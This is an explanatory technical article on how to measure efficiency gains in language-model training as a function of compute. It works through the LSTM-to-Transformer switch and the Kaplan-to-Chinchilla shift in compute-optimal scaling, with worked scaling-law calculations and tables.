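# Scale-dependent and scale-invariant efficiency gains in language models

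## Training compute, loss and the size of an efficiency gain

An efficiency gain in training language models lets a developer reach the same model quality with less computation. If a new method halves the computation needed in both small experiments and the largest training runs, the gain is scale-invariant. If the proportion saved grows or shrinks as runs get bigger, or the method starts to need more computation than the old one, the gain is scale-dependent.

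This difference affects how past progress is interpreted. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the progress they can account for to two changes whose efficiency gains grew with training compute. The main one was the move from recurrent networks to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

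### Compute and loss

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the actual next token. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits.

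The cost of a run is a count of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs (a total here, not a rate per second). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the usual estimate. To produce a prediction for one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2N operations for N parameters. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs roughly twice as much again. That gives 6N per token, and over D tokens:

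C ≈ 6ND

The estimate leaves out the computation that depends on context length, which is a small share of the total for large models. By this estimate, training DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs.

Loss is the average error in predicting the next token. It is calculated as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. Some sources instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, equivalent to spreading probability evenly over about seven tokens.

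Developers still use this number to guide their work. Writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. After OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models in November 2026, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

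Losses are comparable only when they are measured on the same test text, tokenized the same way. Even then, a model whose training data resembles the test text has an advantage. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) wanted to compare training datasets, so they scored their models on benchmark questions instead of by loss, even though the results were noisier.

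### The scaling law

Loss falls with compute in a regular way. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with a sum of three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A₁/N^p + A₂/D^q

E is the irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal predictor would make this much error. The second term is the penalty for a model of finite size, and the third is the penalty for finite training. With C fixed at 6ND, more parameters mean fewer tokens, and some split between the two makes the loss lowest. That split is compute-optimal. Along it both penalties shrink as the same power of C, so the formula reduces to

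L = E + A·C^(−α)

where α = pq/(p + q) is the scaling exponent. The fitted values of p and q, 0.34 and 0.28, give an α of about 0.15. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes about 30% of the reducible loss, L − E. Gundlach and colleagues, with much smaller models, a different tokenizer and different text, found 0.093 for a modern Transformer, or about 19% per tenfold increase. An exponent therefore belongs to a particular set-up, and comparing two methods means fitting both under the same conditions.

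Taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − α·log C, so a log-log plot of reducible loss against compute is a straight line with slope −α and a height that depends on A. The plot requires a value for E, which nobody can observe directly. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted 1.69. Gundlach and colleagues used 1.9 and list other estimates between 1.68 and 2.01. An error of 0.2 in E matters little in a small run with a reducible loss of 2, but it can be a large share of the reducible loss in a very large run. Earlier, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a pure power law without E, while noting that the curve would have to flatten before reaching zero.

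### From a difference in loss to a multiple of compute

If a new method lowers the loss from 2.90 to 2.83, it is hard to judge the size of the gain from the loss alone, so researchers express it in terms of training compute. In an early example from image recognition, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute seven years later.

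Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, named the general measure the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Their recipe has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C by the old method and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute C that has the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach that better performance.
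4. Divide: the CEG is C′/C.

If an old training method needs five times the compute to match a new one, the new method's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 5. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes "effective compute" as the CEG times the compute actually used. A lab with a CEG of 5 therefore gets the same results as if it had used the old method with five times as much compute.

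Davidson and colleagues applied the recipe to techniques added after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. They calculated each CEG at the scale used in the paper that introduced the technique, and said it was unclear how the figures would change with training compute. A single multiplier can't represent such a change. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define a CEG function, f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. The single multiplier is the value of f at one compute budget. A gain is scale-invariant if f is constant.

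The function is always defined for a pair of methods, with the older one as the reference algorithm. If one method stops improving at some level of loss, no amount of compute will let it match the other below that loss, so the CEG is undefined there.

### Four forms of change

An invented example shows what f can do. Take an old method with an irreducible loss of 1.9, a reducible loss of 1.0 at 10^18 FLOPs and an exponent of 0.100. Four proposed changes all match its 10^18-FLOP result with half the compute, so each has a CEG of exactly 2 at that budget. They differ only in their exponents. Setting the two scaling laws equal and solving for compute shows that f grows as C^(1 − α_old/α_new), which gives these values:

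| Change | Exponent | CEG at 10^16 | CEG at 10^18 | CEG at 10^20 | CEG at 10^23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel shift | 0.100 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Steeper line | 0.125 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Converging line | 0.095 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Crossing line | 0.083 | 5 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

With the parallel shift, the new line stays a constant distance below the old one, and the gain is 2 at every budget. The steeper line moves further below the old one as the budget grows, and the saving rises from half to 95% at 10^23. The converging line approaches the old one until little of the gain remains. The crossing line starts as the best of the four but needs five times as much compute as the old method at 10^23, so a developer who chose it based on small runs would have made the wrong choice.

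Two straight lines with different slopes always cross. The steeper line in the table crosses the old one near 3 × 10^16 FLOPs and is worse below that budget. The converging line crosses the old one near 5 × 10^23 FLOPs, just beyond the table's last column, and is worse above that budget. Real curves may also not be straight. Whether a gain counts as growing, shrinking or reversing therefore depends partly on the range of budgets considered.

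*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) applies the same picture to benchmark scores, modeling a system's capability as k·log F + b, where F is training compute. Progress can raise b, which shifts the line up, or k, which makes it steeper. The paper's main estimates assume that progress raises only b. Ho and colleagues wanted to check the alternative but had too few frontier models with widely different compute budgets.

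The size of a gain quoted at 10^23 FLOPs can depend on whether that is the old method's budget or the new one's. The table follows the CEG function and uses the old method's budget, which gives a gain of 20 for the steeper change. The four-step recipe starts from the new method's budget. A run of the new method at 10^23 FLOPs reaches a loss for which the old one would need about 4.2 × 10^24, so the gain is 42. Both figures are correct. The two conventions agree for a parallel shift, which is probably why the difference went largely unnoticed while researchers treated gains as constants.

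### What one budget can and cannot reveal

At 10^18 FLOPs the four changes are indistinguishable. A test at that scale fully determines the parallel shift but gives only one point on each of the other three curves. In practice, nobody knows in advance whether a gain is constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that if researchers did know that a gain was constant, a single test would be enough to measure it, whereas a scale-dependent gain needs tests at many scales.

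A second test at a different compute budget helps distinguish a gain that persists from one that has nearly vanished at 10^23 FLOPs, but the difference in loss can be small. At 10^16 FLOPs, the parallel change in the example gives a loss of 3.38 and the converging change gives 3.35. A slightly mistuned learning rate could hide this gap of 0.03. Gains are also harder to detect in large runs, because a constant gain produces a smaller difference in loss as compute grows. A CEG of 2 lowers the example's loss by 0.07 at 10^18 FLOPs but by only 0.02 at 10^23.

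Some gains are large only in large runs. What, then, can a researcher limited to small runs find?

A gain can be larger at scale and still be detectable in small runs. With the steeper change, a researcher working at 10^18 FLOPs sees a twofold gain and adopts the method, but underestimates what it will be worth at larger budgets. A researcher limited to 10^16 FLOPs would reject the method, because at that budget it does worse than the existing one, so for them the gain is detectable only at scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility of algorithms that do harm in small runs but would help in large ones. Conversely, a scale-invariant gain can be very hard to detect. A constant CEG of 1.02 would lower the example's loss by about 0.002 at 10^18 FLOPs, which random variation between runs could easily hide, and by even less at higher budgets.

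Whether researchers can detect a gain depends on its size relative to the noise at the available compute budget. Some of that noise comes from unequal tuning. Researchers have usually spent years tuning the established method, so a new method with a modest advantage can perform worse simply because it is less well tuned. Forethought argues that this obstacle disappears at large scale for gains that grow with compute. A method with a thousandfold advantage would still easily outperform the established one even if a poor implementation lost nine tenths of that advantage. On this view, a large compute budget partly substitutes for good research judgement.

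People can come up with an idea while working at small scale but need a larger model to confirm that it works. Epoch AI suggests that training on human feedback and training models to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, even though people could have come up with both ideas at small scale, or did. Epoch AI also quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that lots of innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." These are the converging and crossing lines of the table, where small runs readily show a gain that shrinks or reverses at larger scale.

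Detecting a gain in small training runs does not establish its size at larger scales. A researcher who tested the steeper change at 10^17 and 10^18 FLOPs would measure gains of about 1.3 and 2. Those results would be enough to justify adopting the change, and might suggest that the gain is growing. But the researcher would have to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude, with no training runs in that range, to reach the figure of 20 at 10^23 FLOPs.

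## From LSTMs to Transformers: a gain that grows with compute

Until about 2017, most leading language models were recurrent networks, most commonly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). The Transformer then replaced them. Researchers have claimed a larger scale-dependent gain for this switch than for any other change to language models, and the evidence for the gain's size comes mainly from one set of small experiments.

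### How each design uses earlier text

An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size list of numbers, the cell state c, from each token to the next. At token t it updates the state and produces an output h:

c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · g_t

h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

Here g_t is new content, which the network computes from the current token and its previous output. The multiplications are element by element, and f, i and o are "gates" with values between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old state to keep, the input gate i how much new content to add, and the output gate o how much to pass on. The network has to fit everything it retains about earlier text into c and h. To use a name that appeared 500 tokens ago, it must have preserved that name through 500 updates.

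A Transformer keeps a separate record of every earlier token. At each position it computes a query vector q, compares it with a key vector k_j for each earlier token j, and takes a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors v_j:

output = Σ w_j · v_j, with w_j proportional to exp(q·k_j/√d)

where d is the length of the key vectors. The name from 500 tokens ago is now a single comparison away. In exchange, the memory and computation needed for each new token grow with the length of the text.

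Direct access to earlier text may matter more in larger runs because, once a model has learned which words tend to follow which, more of its remaining loss depends on text further back. A small model trained on little text can still improve a lot by learning those local patterns. Kaplan and colleagues found a pattern that fits this account when they trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same data with contexts of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the Transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. Among Transformers, the larger models also gained more from each extension of the context. These results don't prove that memory is the cause, because the two designs differ in other ways.

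Transformers also process all the tokens in a training text at once, while an LSTM processes them one at a time. This makes training much faster on a GPU but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, so a compute-equivalent gain measured in FLOPs doesn't include the speedup.

### The scaling experiment

Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs on samples of C4, a large collection of filtered web pages, using eight V100s, which are data-centre GPUs from 2017. They varied the hidden dimension, the length of the vector that represents each token, in eight steps from 32 to 256. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs had 1.6 to 11.2 million. They trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual compute-optimal ratio, which ensured that no run stopped before reaching the best loss available for its compute.

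A poorly chosen learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter adjustment, could easily determine the outcome of such a comparison. The researchers put the same effort into tuning both designs. They searched rates from 0.001 to 0.1 at four or more model sizes, refined the search in smaller steps, and fitted a trend to set the rate at the remaining sizes.

For the LSTM, they took most other settings from a 2017 recipe by Melis and colleagues for a 10-million-parameter model. They used a single layer, which did better than two layers at both the smallest and the largest size they tested. They also removed dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network to stop it from memorizing a small dataset.

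The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, according to the paper's November 2026 revision. Most commentary, including Epoch AI's, quotes the figure of 6.28 from the November 2025 version. The researchers also built a Transformer with older components and found almost the same scaling exponent as for the modern one. The steeper slope therefore seems to have come with the original Transformer rather than with later refinements.

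### From two fits to a CEG function

The revised paper gives these scaling laws, with an irreducible loss of 1.9 for both designs:

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

To find the CEG function, give the LSTM a budget C and ask what budget C′ brings the Transformer to the same loss. The irreducible terms cancel:

39.7 · C^(−0.067) = 86.2 · C′^(−0.093)

Solving for C′ gives

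C′ = (86.2/39.7)^(1/0.093) · C^(0.067/0.093) ≈ 4,174 · C^0.7204

and the gain is the ratio of the two budgets:

f(C) = C/C′ ≈ C^0.2796 / 4,174

At 10^16 FLOPs, f is about 7, and it grows by a factor of 1.9 with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. Gundlach and colleagues put the 2023 frontier at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs. For an LSTM trained with that much compute, f is about 365, so a Transformer would reach the same loss with 3.6 × 10^19 FLOPs.

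But the models at the 2023 frontier were Transformers. If 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs is instead the Transformer's budget, the same two equations imply that the LSTM would need about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOPs to match it, or 3,600 times as much. Measured this way, the gain grows by a factor of 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute.

| Budget (FLOPs) | LSTM loss | Transformer loss | Gain if the LSTM has this budget | Gain if the Transformer has it |
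| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^16 | 5.26 | 4.70 | 7 | 15 |
| 10^18 | 4.37 | 3.73 | 26 | 91 |
| 10^20 | 3.71 | 3.09 | 94 | 540 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.21 | 2.66 | 365 | 3,600 |

The gain of 365 is the factor by which the Transformer would have reduced the compute needed to match a particular LSTM that nobody trained. The gain of 3,600 is how many times more compute a developer without the Transformer would have needed to match a model that did exist. Effective compute is the CEG times the compute actually used, so the 3,600 figure is the right one for calculating it. This figure is also less certain, because it relies on the LSTM's curve at a budget hundreds of millions of times larger than any LSTM run in the experiment.

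By either measure, this is the "steeper line" described earlier. A researcher limited to 10^16 FLOPs would have seen a sevenfold saving and adopted the Transformer, but would have found it much harder to predict that the saving would grow about fiftyfold.

These calculations are sensitive to rounding in the exponents. An exponent printed as 0.067 could be anything from 0.0665 to 0.0675. With the coefficients held fixed, rounding in the two exponents allows a gain between about 220 and 610 at the LSTM's budget, or between 1,600 and 8,200 at the Transformer's. Even within the range of the experiment, at a loss of 5.3, the rounded fits give a gain of 6.8, while the paper reports 7.9.

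### How far to trust the extrapolation

The figure of 365 is the product of two factors. The first is the gain of 7 at 10^16 FLOPs, where Gundlach and colleagues had training runs of both designs. The second, about 51, comes from extending two fitted lines across six orders of magnitude of compute, so a small error in either slope compounds over that range.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by widening and narrowing the gap between the exponents by 25% while holding the curves in place at 10^16 FLOPs. Their total efficiency gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. For the LSTM-to-Transformer step, the choice of whose budget to hold fixed affects the uncertainty as well as the estimate. If the Transformer has the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP budget and only the LSTM's exponent changes, the rounded fits give a range similar to that of the total gain, about 500 to 39,000. If the LSTM has that budget, the range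 is about 140 to 980.

An error of 25% seems plausible. The gap is only 0.026, so 25% of it is 0.0065, or about a tenth of the LSTM's exponent. The researchers fitted only points above 10^16 FLOPs, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17, so the LSTM's slope was estimated from less than one order of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI also objects that the strength of the scale dependence might itself change with scale, in which case no straight line fitted over this range would be reliable at other scales.

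Gundlach and colleagues could check the Transformer's exponent against work by Porian and colleagues, who used the same tokenizer and found values from 0.092 to 0.106. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, so they had no similar check for the LSTM's exponent. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the scaling relationship.

Their own dropout test suggests how much settings can matter. Removing dropout lowered the loss of an LSTM with 3.3 million parameters from 6.5 to 5.9. By the LSTM's fitted scaling law, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times the compute, which is as large as the Transformer's whole advantage at that scale. A setting with the same proportional effect at every size would shift the LSTM's line without changing its slope. But a setting that suits small LSTMs and holds back larger ones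 would change the slope, which could make the extrapolation wrong.

Depth is one possible explanation for the growing gain. The Transformers kept a fixed ratio of width to depth, so they grew from about 2 layers to 16 over the experiment, while every LSTM had one. A single layer was a reasonable choice at these sizes, but probably not for an LSTM trained with 10^22 FLOPs. Also, as the LSTMs grew, most of the added parameters went into vocabulary tables and few into the recurrent layer, which carries information from earlier text. A table of 50,257 tokens with 32 numbers each takes 1.6 million parameters, the full size of the smallest models, while a one-layer LSTM with a hidden dimension of 256 has only about half a million parameters outside such tables.

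Two training choices may have biased the result in opposite directions. Training sequences were only 128 tokens long, which gave the Transformer little distant text to use. Its advantage might have been larger with the 1,024-token contexts that Kaplan and colleagues used. But the researchers propagated the LSTM's training signal back through only 32 tokens at a time, a common way to save memory, so the LSTM had less opportunity than the Transformer to learn long-range dependencies, even within those 128 tokens.

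Gundlach and colleagues cite an outside estimate, by Sanderson and colleagues, that the switch to Transformers was worth 20 to 50 times the compute at an intermediate scale of around 10^19 FLOPs. The fitted lines give a gain of 49 times at that scale if the budget is the LSTM's, and about 220 times if it is the Transformer's. This makes a gain in the tens by 10^19 FLOPs fairly believable. Only the fitted lines support the estimates for the next three orders of magnitude, up to the 2023 frontier.

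### Whether architecture changes exponents

A gain that grows with compute requires the two designs to have different scaling exponents, but much of the earlier work suggested that architecture rarely changes the exponent. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, which apply several layers of processing at each token. As training data increased, loss fell at almost exactly the same rate for both, with an exponent of about 0.066. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) compared several Transformer designs and a Transformer-LSTM hybrid on machine translation, and again found little difference in the exponent.

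Neither result directly contradicts the LSTM experiment. Hestness and colleagues compared two recurrent designs, and the translation study's recurrent model was part Transformer. Both studies also measured how loss falls with data rather than with compute. In the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the compute exponent is pq/(p + q), where p describes the benefit of more parameters and q the benefit of more data. If two designs both had a q of 0.28, but one had a p of 0.34 and the other a p of 0.20, their compute exponents would be 0.154 and 0.117. An LSTM that made poorer use of additional parameters could therefore have the same data exponent as a Transformer but a lower compute exponent.

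The closest precedent for a difference in slopes comes from speech. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, trained LSTMs and Transformers to predict the next moments of audio, using 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands and queries. Reducible loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the Transformer, and both curves approached the same irreducible loss. This gives some support to the shared irreducible loss of 1.9 in the language experiment. If the LSTM's irreducible loss were higher, the CEG would be undefined at the lowest losses.

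The gain also grows with compute in speech, but more slowly than in text. The speech exponents imply that it grows by a factor of 1.4 for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute budget, compared with 1.9 for text. Over six orders of magnitude, the gain grows by a factor of about 8 in speech and 48 in text. The LSTM was also better than the Transformer at small sizes, so a researcher who tested only small speech models would have rejected the design that scaled better.

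Theorists disagree about whether such differences should exist. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models, and that changes to architecture or data affect only the coefficients. On their account, one part of the loss is inversely proportional to the model's width, another to its depth, and a third to the cube root of training time. The cube root comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities. Together, the three parts give exponents of 1/3 for model size and data, and therefore 1/6 for compute. Liu and Gore show that published losses from three families of models are consistent with these values.

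All three families are Transformers, and the depth mechanism concerns how Transformer layers average out one another's errors. The theory could therefore be right about changes within the Transformer family without settling whether an LSTM belongs to that family. It still raises two doubts about the LSTM fits. First, the Transformer exponent of 0.093 is well below 1/6, so if the theory is right, the small runs had not yet reached their long-run slope. Second, if LSTMs have a similar depth penalty, holding them at one layer leaves a loss that more width cannot remove, which makes their measured slope too shallow.

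A related theoretical paper, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), uses statistical properties of a text collection to predict the exponent for how fast loss falls with data. It finds the prediction compatible with both GPT-2-style and Llama-style Transformers. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted range of 0.116 to 0.166 covers nearly all the measured values. This again compares Transformers with one another, and the exponents describe scaling with data.

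*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that exponents can differ even among Transformers. One change it tests rescales the signal between blocks of layers and adds back the output of an early block. The gain from this change over a standard Transformer rose from 1.12 at 10^18 FLOPs to 1.25 at 10^20. For a version that also grows deeper partway through training by copying its middle layers, the gain rose from 1.30 to 1.55. The researchers then trained this deeper design with eight times the largest compute used in the fits, and its loss was 0.03 lower than forecast. They estimate a gain of 1.8 at that budget, based on the fitted curve for the standard Transformer rather than an actual training run.

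Changing an exponent is evidently possible, but these gains grow by only 5% to 10% for every tenfold increase in compute, compared with 90% for the switch from LSTMs. Chen and colleagues also found that the design with the extra signal lost its advantage in exponent when they trained it with settings tuned for the standard Transformer. This strengthens the worry that the LSTM could have had a steeper line with careful tuning at every size, since most of its settings came from a recipe for a single model size.

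### Recurrent models at larger scale

If the LSTM's shallow slope came from its fixed-size memory, modern recurrent models should have the same weakness. The best test so far is of xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM from a group that includes Sepp Hochreiter, co-inventor of the original. It stores its memory as matrices instead of a single list of numbers, processes training text in parallel chunks, and alternates its recurrent layers with feedforward layers like those in Transformers. Its memory still has a fixed size, however long the text.

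In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, using up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs. This exceeds the 2023 frontier of 1.3 × 10^22, so the comparison reaches that scale without extrapolation. At equal compute, xLSTM had a lower loss than the Transformer across the whole range. At 22 tokens per parameter, the exponents were 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the Transformer. These values are not comparable with 0.067 and 0.093 because the fits have no irreducible loss. The Transformer's exponent was also slightly higher at every other ratio they could compare. Taken at face value, the difference at 22 tokens per parameter would roughly halve xLSTM's advantage over five orders of magnitude of compute.

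Part of that advantage comes from counting all the compute attention uses, some of which the usual 6ND estimate leaves out. Beck and colleagues used contexts of 8,192 tokens, where comparing each token with all earlier ones takes a lot of compute. Recurrent layers use less, which leaves room for a larger model with the same total compute, and the advantage grew as contexts lengthened. Tuning may also have helped, because this time both designs used a training recipe derived from one for xLSTM.

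Even allowing for that, a fixed-size memory does not seem to force a much shallower slope. The older LSTM's weakness may have had more to do with its small memory, lack of depth or training method. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) focuses on training, using a separate teacher model to help a recurrent network learn. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the performance gap between the recurrent network and its teacher narrowed as both grew, whereas the gap between LSTMs and Transformers widened with scale, though the models in the TinyStories test were small.

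The Transformer's gain therefore depends heavily on the algorithm it is compared with. Compared with a one-layer LSTM with 2017 settings, the gain is about 7 at 10^16 FLOPs and probably in the hundreds or thousands at the 2023 frontier. Compared with xLSTM, at the context length Beck and colleagues used, the gain is below 1 and changes little with compute.

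## From Kaplan to Chinchilla: dividing compute between model size and data

Developers achieved another large gain with the Transformer by changing only its size and the amount of text they trained it on.

A budget of 10^22 FLOPs can train a model of 40 billion parameters on about 40 billion tokens, or one of 10 billion parameters on about 170 billion tokens, according to the estimate C ≈ 6ND. Researchers describe the compute-optimal model size with a power law, N ∝ C^a. Since the budget fixes ND, the compute-optimal number of tokens grows as C^(1−a).

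In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the optimal model size grows as compute raised to the power 0.73. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model more than five times as large but less than double the training data. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.5, which means that for the same tenfold increase in compute, model size and data should each grow by a factor of about 3.2.

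### The Chinchilla experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways. First, they trained models of 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, using four training lengths for each size, and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. This gave a = 0.50. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs and trained models of many sizes at each. At a given budget, the plot of loss against model size forms a valley, with the best size at its lowest point. The best sizes across the nine budgets gave a = 0.49. Third, they fitted the three-term loss formula to all the runs and got a = 0.46.

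"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" ran a large-scale test with the compute budget of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The paper estimated that the best model size for that budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The test model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It correctly answered 67.6% of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions on 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It also had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of text.

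Chinchilla's larger training set was more likely to contain passages from the test text, so Hoffmann and colleagues gave more weight to benchmarks like MMLU than to loss. They changed the optimizer, the tokenizer and the mix of training data, so the new allocation may not explain Chinchilla's whole advantage. But in a separate comparison at 10^21 FLOPs, the model size recommended by their rule also clearly outperformed the size recommended by Kaplan's.

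### The gain as a function of compute

Gundlach and colleagues derived a CEG function for the switch between the two rules, which they call M(C). They assume that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives the true loss for any combination of size and data. They then work out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule, which is

N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) · C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10^4 · C^0.27

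Putting these into the formula L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 gives the reducible loss of a model that follows the rule:

L − 1.69 = 28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756

The two terms are the penalties for limited size and limited data. Solving the compute-optimal scaling law for compute shows what the best allocation needs to reach a loss of L:

C′ = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.512

The gain is the ratio C/C′:

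M(C) = 1.85 × 10^(−20) · C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

At 10^22 FLOPs, for example, the two penalties are 0.10 and 0.44. A compute-optimal run could reach the same loss with 2.9 × 10^21 FLOPs, so M is 3.4.

| Budget (FLOPs) | Size by Kaplan's rule | Tokens per parameter by Kaplan's rule | Best size by the formula | M(C) | M(C) with refitted constants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
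| 10^16 | 1.7 million | 560 | 10 million | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 10^18 | 50 million | 67 | 81 million | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion | 8 | 640 million | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10^22 | 41 billion | 1 | 5.2 billion | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10^23 | 220 billion | 0.3 | 15 billion | 7.3 | 3.9 |

The network and its training algorithm stay the same, but the gain grows because Kaplan's rule moves further from the best allocation as budgets rise. Under the rule, the model is about twice the best size at 10^20 FLOPs, 8 times at 10^22 and 15 times at 10^23. If it were always twice the best size, both penalties would shrink at the normal rate, and the same proportion of compute would be wasted at every budget. Instead, the data penalty falls only as C^(−0.0756), about half as fast as the reducible loss of a compute-optimal run, and by 10^23 FLOPs it makes up 87% of the remaining reducible loss. At still larger budgets,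 M roughly triples with every tenfold increase in compute.

In these figures, the Kaplan-style run has a fixed compute budget. If the compute-optimal run has the 10^23 FLOPs instead, a developer following Kaplan's rule would need about 26 times as much compute to match it.

The constants in the formula are also doubtful. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure and found that the formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the constants too coarsely, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The published formula implies about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The refitted constants give about 20 and an exponent of 0.51, in line with the two other methods. The table's last column repeats the calculation with these constants, which almost halve the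 gain at 10^23 FLOPs.

The gain at 10^16 FLOPs is probably exaggerated, because Kaplan's N leaves out the vocabulary embeddings while Hoffmann's N includes them. A model with 1.7 million parameters by Kaplan's count may have about 7 million in total, which is much closer to the best size.

### What caused the error

This difference in counting was also part of the original error. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result on two collections of web text and then corrected the method one step at a time:

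| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kaplan's method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Output layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Batch size and optimizer tuned, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting values are above 0.73 because Kaplan's raw measurements gave 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues used the same batch size (the number of tokens processed between parameter updates) for most of their runs, and it was too large for small models. They adjusted for this afterwards and got 0.73.

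Kaplan and colleagues left out the vocabulary tables because, without them, models of different depths followed a single trend. But they also left out the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every word in the vocabulary and takes significant computation. Porian and colleagues found that leaving it out understates compute by about 10% in their larger models and 90% in their smallest.

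Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. Small models needed about that much text or less in total, so they had to train for longer than was efficient to finish warmup. This made the best amount of data look too high at small compute budgets, so it seemed to grow too slowly with compute.

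The remaining correction was to tune the batch size, learning rate and one other optimizer setting for each model size. Better warmup and this tuning each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest compute budgets but made little difference at the largest.

Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed Kaplan's learning-rate schedule, which was designed for about 130 billion tokens, so the learning rate had barely begun to fall when the shorter runs ended. Porian and colleagues found that correcting this changed the exponent by only 0.03, and their final set-up reached 0.5 without learning-rate decay. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still attributes the error to Kaplan's use of early, unconverged stages of training.

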